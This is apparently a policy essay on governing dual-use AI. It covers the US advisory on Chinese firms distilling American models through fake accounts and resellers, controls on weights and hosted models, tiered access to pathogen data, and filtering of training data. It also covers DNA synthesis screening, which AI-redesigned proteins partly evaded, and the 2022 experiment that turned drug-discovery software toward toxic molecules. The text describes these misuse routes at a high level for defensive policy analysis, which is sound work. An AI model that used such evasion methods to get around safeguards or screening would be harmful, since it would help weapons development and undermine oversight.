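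On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had used false accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and had switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

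The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. That criticism is fair, though it does not show how much the data improved the model. The agencies were more cautious about responsibility, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry had responded to earlier American accusations by saying that they lacked evidence, that Chinese companies had done years of basic research, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also took the speed with which Chinese models followed American ones as a sign of independent work. A short gap is ambiguous evidence, because a company with early access to a rival's model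 could also copy it quickly.

The amount of copying is hard to judge from outside, but documents from Chinese organisations give some support to the American claims. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records, which found Chinese developers using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Better detection would slow the next model, but the answers already collected would remain useful.

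Distillation weakens the chip controls because a developer short of computing power can partly make up for the shortage by training on the answers of another developer's model. It is also the government's best reason to treat access to a model as a transfer of technology. But one ordinary conversation reveals almost nothing about how a model works, and distillation draws on millions of them combined. A rule aimed at distillation would address the volume of use and links between accounts, which the June letter did not.

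The agencies recommend, among other measures, that AI companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. This would make stolen data less useful without revealing which accounts had been caught. But an innocent customer, such as a software company testing its product with thousands of similar questions, could also get worse answers and never learn why. Suspending the account and allowing an appeal seems fairer, although it alerts the distiller.

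### The three controls on methods, weights and hosted models

The table compares how effective each kind of control can be for published methods, released weights and hosted models, which their makers keep on their own servers.

| | Published methods | Released weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Almost nothing after publication | Can stop a release, but cannot recall copies | Can keep weights from leaving the maker; doubtful legal basis for ordinary access |
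| Catch-all clause | No seller who knows the reader | Weak, because the developer cannot know who will download | Strong against known customers, weak against hidden ones |
| Declarations | Nothing to count | Can cover training and release, but not later copies | Can cover large customers, incidents and safeguards |

Governments should probably not restrict published methods. A control would burden the researchers who obey it, while everyone else could still use the published paper. The encryption controls are good evidence for this, since one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies backed them and they still could not contain a method that fits in a book.

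Controls on open-weight models have to apply mainly before the developer uploads the weights. A law could require developers to test a model first and report the results, or forbid the release of models above some level of danger. At that stage officials can regulate the developer like any other seller, because they can identify and penalise it. Such a law would disadvantage outside researchers, who use open weights to study models, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a supplier. It would also bind only developers in countries that adopted it. After the release, officials can still monitor large data centres that run the model for many users, but not people who run a smaller model at home.

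Hosted models are easier to control after sale than any chemical or chip. The maker can keep records of requests, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5, and can cut off a customer's access at once. The June letter was a crude use of this power because it sorted people by nationality, which Anthropic did not record. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow this. A know-your-customer check for heavy users and for sensitive functions would be more precise. The approved list for Mythos 5 came close to this, and it resembles the idea of trusted buyers familiar to chemical exporters.

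Such checks would have to extend to resellers, since the distillers in the September advisory used them to conceal their identities. The checks would also cost money and reduce privacy, so it makes sense to exempt people who only ask for a recipe or help with homework. A spending threshold alone would not catch 500 accounts spending $100 each, so companies would also need to compare payment details and patterns of questions across accounts, and perhaps share that information with one another.

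How long a control on a hosted model remains effective depends on how far behind open-weight models are. If the best open-weight models are six months behind, the control delays a determined user by about six months, or less if the user only needs an ability that open models already have. That delay can still be valuable for a model like Mythos 5, because it gives software companies time to repair the flaws the model finds. The delay would be wasted if the order imposing the control also cut off the people doing the repairs, as the June letter did for two weeks.

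## Open datasets in chemistry and biology

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. Its software proposes molecules and normally penalizes those likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons, the company's researchers reversed this penalty so that the software looked for poisons. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. They had built the software from public data and open-source code, so export controls had no sale to block.

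The experiment showed how easily a tool for designing medicines can be used to design molecules predicted to be toxic. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so it did not show that they were as toxic as predicted. The output did include known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, which is some evidence that the predictions were not arbitrary. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, considers the ease of redirecting the software a serious danger, whether or not the new molecules would have worked.

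Anyone who wanted to use such a list would still have to make the molecules, and making one as a weapon would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention even if the molecule isn't listed in the convention's schedules. The OPCW's working group on AI cited this experiment in its report.

Withdrawing the toxicity data would have been a poor response. Chemists collect these data to keep medicines from poisoning patients, and software trained without any information about poisons cannot screen them out. In biology, some researchers believe they can identify a much smaller set of data that contributes a lot to dangerous uses but little to most ordinary ones.

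### What a schedule of data would list

A control list that named particular datasets, as the Australia Group names particular chemicals, would be easy to understand but also easy to evade. Anyone can rename a file, split it or merge it with another without making the data less useful. A laboratory can test for a chemical because its structure is fixed, but a dataset may be almost as useful with a tenth of its records missing.

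A list could instead name kinds of data, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention names families of chemicals. It might cover, for example, measurements that link a virus's genes to how well it spreads. An entry could also set a minimum size, so that it would cover a collection of 200,000 virus variants made for training AI but not a paper reporting on 20. This design is more promising, although scientists would often disagree about borderline datasets.

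Either kind of list has to take effect before the data are published, like a control on algorithms. Hostile readers could also use a detailed list to learn which data are worth having, the same problem governments faced with Novichok, so listing broad kinds of data is safer.

### Five levels of access

In February 2026, *Science* published a proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and others for five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the safety levels of biological laboratories. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the proposal to a conference on the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary conference endorsed controls on data.

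The table summarises the levels as Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe them in a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below | Open to anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to change hosts | Users with a verified identity |
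| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how they spread or resist treatment | Approved uses, in a secure computing facility |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed advance screening, in a secure computing facility |

The secure facilities at levels 3 and 4 are called trusted research environments. Researchers send their program to the host, which runs it on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England. The host has much the same control over users as the maker of a hosted AI model has.

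Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts which strains of influenza will escape a vaccine, and the data it needs are at level 3. The team would prove its identity, explain the project and wait for approval. It would then train the model inside the facility without downloading the data. The model's weights would contain much of what it learned from the data, so the team probably could not publish them either, which means that controls on data also restrict some models.

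The scientist who leads a project would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool, and a committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, but not to data that already exist.

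Much of this is meant to avoid repeating past mistakes. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, decide who may see people's genetic data. Their decisions can take months, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are hard to appeal. A deadline and a right of appeal would help, but only if the government pays for enough reviewers. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure facilities able to train AI are expensive, and want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories can use.

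### How much data would stay open

On Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Bioinfohazards*, an interviewer asked Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of the Science article, whether about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0. Pannu called this "a pretty good guess" but said nobody has the figures. Levels 3 and 4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer.

The share of all data understates the effect on virologists. They are a minority of biologists, but they may spend their whole careers working with the 1% that would be covered. Level 1 alone would cover new genomes of viruses that infect crops and livestock, so it would affect many people whose work has nothing to do with human pandemics. The burden at that level would be light, though, closer to opening a library account than applying for an export licence.

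The most sensitive new data do fairly well on the transfer tests, even though data are easy to copy. Few laboratories produce them, replacing them takes skilled and expensive experiments, and operators of a secure facility can monitor and stop their use. Older data fail on most of these points because copies are already widely available. The proposal is therefore more valuable if future datasets are much more informative than existing ones.

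It also assumes that data on what viruses do matter more than genetic sequences alone, which researchers have only begun to test. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true, but they note that several models already predict some viral traits from sequences. If models keep getting better at this, the upper levels would protect less than planned, and regulators would have to restrict a lot more ordinary data at level 1. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be.

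A national rule would leave other countries free to publish. Pannu thinks governments share an interest here, because a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state that cannot protect its own people from it. That is a reasonable argument for cooperation, but governments would find it much harder to agree on which files to restrict than on the aim. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders also cannot easily judge what a model might learn from private or state-held data they have never seen.

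### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States already restricts some data according to who receives them. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 (28 CFR Part 202) prohibits or limits deals that give large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or to companies and people tied to them.

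The rule works much like an end-user control on exports, with a quantity threshold for each kind of data. It applies to genetic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or health records of more than 10,000 people. A company must add up its deals with the same buyer over the previous 12 months, so it cannot avoid the rule by selling the data in small batches. When it sells the data to a buyer in any other foreign country, its contract must forbid resale to the six countries the rule targets. The EU's "No Russia" clause restricts resale of electronics in the same way, and both are weak at controlling later buyers.

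The rule shows that a government can write a workable control on data, with units, thresholds and named destinations. It protects Americans from spying and blackmail, but does very little about weapons. It excludes both data from open-access repositories and pathogen data mixed in with human genetic data. Both exclusions apply to a database of virus measurements that anyone can download.

The same approach could be extended to private sales of pathogen data between companies, but it would not suit science, where researchers usually publish for everyone. A researcher who posts a file has no buyer to check, so the rule would first have to require accounts, as the five-level proposal does.

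### Leaving data out of training

AI developers can also keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing the relevant data before training. This needs no new law, and it works even on open-weight models.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is the best-known example in biology. It learns from DNA roughly as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 7 billion parameters, or weights, and one with 40 billion, which was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals, plants and fungi, and published the training data along with the weights.

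The exclusion had the effect Brixi and colleagues wanted. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the excluded viruses' genomes, and its scores were unrelated to how well proteins from human viruses work. When they tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were close to random. They did not train an otherwise identical model on the full data, so nobody knows exactly how much ability the exclusion removed. ESM3's developers did compare filtered and unfiltered versions of their protein-design model, and the filtered version did worse on tasks involving viruses.

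Leaving every virus that infects a eukaryote out of Evo 2's training data also means that the model is little help to a scientist who wants to protect cassava or cattle from a virus. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems use all the data available, so a developer who excludes a lot of data may fall behind one who does not.

#### The Deep Ignorance experiment

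Removing one subject from ordinary text is harder than removing a group of genomes, because nobody has labelled every web page by subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether an automatic filter could do it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text without the documents that the filter linked to biological threats.

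The filter had two stages. A program flagged documents by searching for terms on a list, and a small AI classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless to publish. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. On a harder version of the test, which never showed a model the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of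 general knowledge.

The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Those safeguards mostly train a finished model to suppress dangerous information, whereas filtering keeps that information out of the training data. This makes filtering one of the more durable protections available for open-weight models.

The results come with several limits:

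- The models were small and weak even for their size, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.
- A filtered model can still use information that a person or a search engine gives it.
- The method seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, such as producing abusive text.
- Keyword lists catch too much. In the final stage of training, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, so it judged nearly half of those caught by keywords to be harmless.

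People can also sometimes restore knowledge that developers have removed, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Filtering training data and grading access to data support each other. A gap in a model's knowledge lasts longer if the missing data are hard to get. Controls on the most sensitive data could also make it safer to publish models openly, which is how most academic biologists share their work. Each developer now decides alone what to leave out. A common standard would at least let outsiders compare what different models exclude.

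### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A genome sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone unless someone turns it into physical material. Many laboratories do this by ordering DNA from companies that synthesize it. Screening those orders shifts control from information back to a physical product, which has a seller, a buyer and a delivery address.

A typical order goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends the company the DNA sequence it wants.
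2. The company checks that the customer exists and has a lawful use for the DNA.
3. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
4. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it.
5. The company fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

The database works like a control list and the customer check like a catch-all clause, so each can make up for weaknesses in the other. DNA sellers also have an advantage over chemical exporters because they must read the true sequence to make the DNA, whereas a smuggler can put a false label on a drum of chemicals.

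Matching depends on the ordered sequence resembling one in the database. AI software can now design proteins that may do the same job as a natural protein despite having a rather different sequence. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested how well four screening programs detect such proteins. The Microsoft-led team redesigned 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants, which the programs did not detect reliably. After updates, the programs detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

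The test is encouraging because developers can repair a weakness in software within months, much faster than states can amend a treaty. But Wittmann and colleagues predicted which variants would work without making them, so the 97% is uncertain for some of the same reasons as the 2022 toxicity scores. They warned the screening companies before publishing and put their most sensitive data under graded access.

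NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA synthesis company could use the mark to see where a design came from. This would mainly help with tools whose developers adopt the mark, so a missing mark would not prove that an order was safe.

### The screening rules in 2026

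Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, and companies turned it into industry standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data.

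In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask whether they had. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

The new policy again covers federally funded researchers, who must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from officially approved suppliers. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that these suppliers must verify customers and screen orders, and that the requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, with all of them in force by October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

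Endy and two other biosecurity experts also pointed out weaknesses:

- **Coverage:** The policy does not bind researchers without federal money, or anyone outside the United States.
- **Length:** It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (letters of DNA), which Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers a loophole.
- **Old machines:** It applies to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back those already in laboratories but does not make them do so.
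- **Staff and money:** The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to do most of the work in a short time, without adequate funding.

The funding condition may extend screening beyond federally funded customers. A company that wants those customers has to set up screening, and may then find it simpler to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad too, since foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

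A company that sells only to private buyers has no such incentive to screen, and a malicious customer would look for that kind of company. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap with legislation and says suitable text already exists. Legislation seems the right step, because a grant condition is least likely to sway the companies least willing to screen.

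Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of suppliers would both screen and recognise dangerous sequences. That would strongly deter someone who fears discovery, but it would leave more than a quarter of suppliers without effective screening. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are weak.

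### New restrictions or defences at the point of use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should sit downstream of AI models, where someone tries to cause the harm. In their example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can examine the sender and the link. They also argue that keeping AI out of the wrong hands is hard to enforce, and that trying to do so leaves society badly prepared if the attempt fails.

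In biology, the argument favours DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccines over limits on data. These defences work whether a dangerous design came from AI, a textbook or a trained virologist, and some also protect against natural outbreaks. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, and recommends earlier detection through methods such as wastewater and air monitoring. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's defensive uses as to its dangers.

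An email service can miss one fraud in a hundred and still do its job, but a single missed virus could start a pandemic. Downstream defences also depend on slow physical work. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of receiving the genome, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer. If AI speeds up the design of pathogens more than those steps, defenders will fall behind, and even a modest delay from data controls would help.

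Pannu makes a related argument from uncertainty. Experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and nobody can withdraw dangerous data once the files have spread, so restrictions would come too late if they waited for proof of harm. In an interview for Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu said that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should be able to download them anonymously. The White House's Genesis Mission, by contrast, aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets.

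The strongest evidence on the harm restrictions could do comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A researcher in China published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020 without asking the government's permission. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The Science proposal would let an expert panel lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew that a pandemic had begun, so the panel might not have met.

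Scientists' career incentives are another obstacle. Universities promote people for publishing papers, code and models that others can use. An academic who sits on promotion committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that most committees would not count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. Running a secure service also costs money for years after a grant ends. Supporters of such a service can answer that a shared facility would bring together data now held in separate laboratories. Judd (2026) argues in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that bringing biological data together in general would help research as well as security.

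Restricting data is probably a mistake in most of chemistry, where the data also help make medicines safer and governments can monitor precursors instead. The case for restriction is stronger for new data on what makes human viruses more dangerous, because so few laboratories produce them. Even there, screening all DNA orders deserves priority, since it covers designs based on data that are already public.

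If governments adopt the data levels, they should reverse the default in the proposed outbreak exception. Restrictions on data about a newly discovered human virus could lapse automatically for, say, 90 days unless the panel voted to keep them. Slow decisions by the panel would then delay the restrictions instead of vaccine development. However, some dangerous measurements would become permanently public, including some about viruses that never caused a pandemic.
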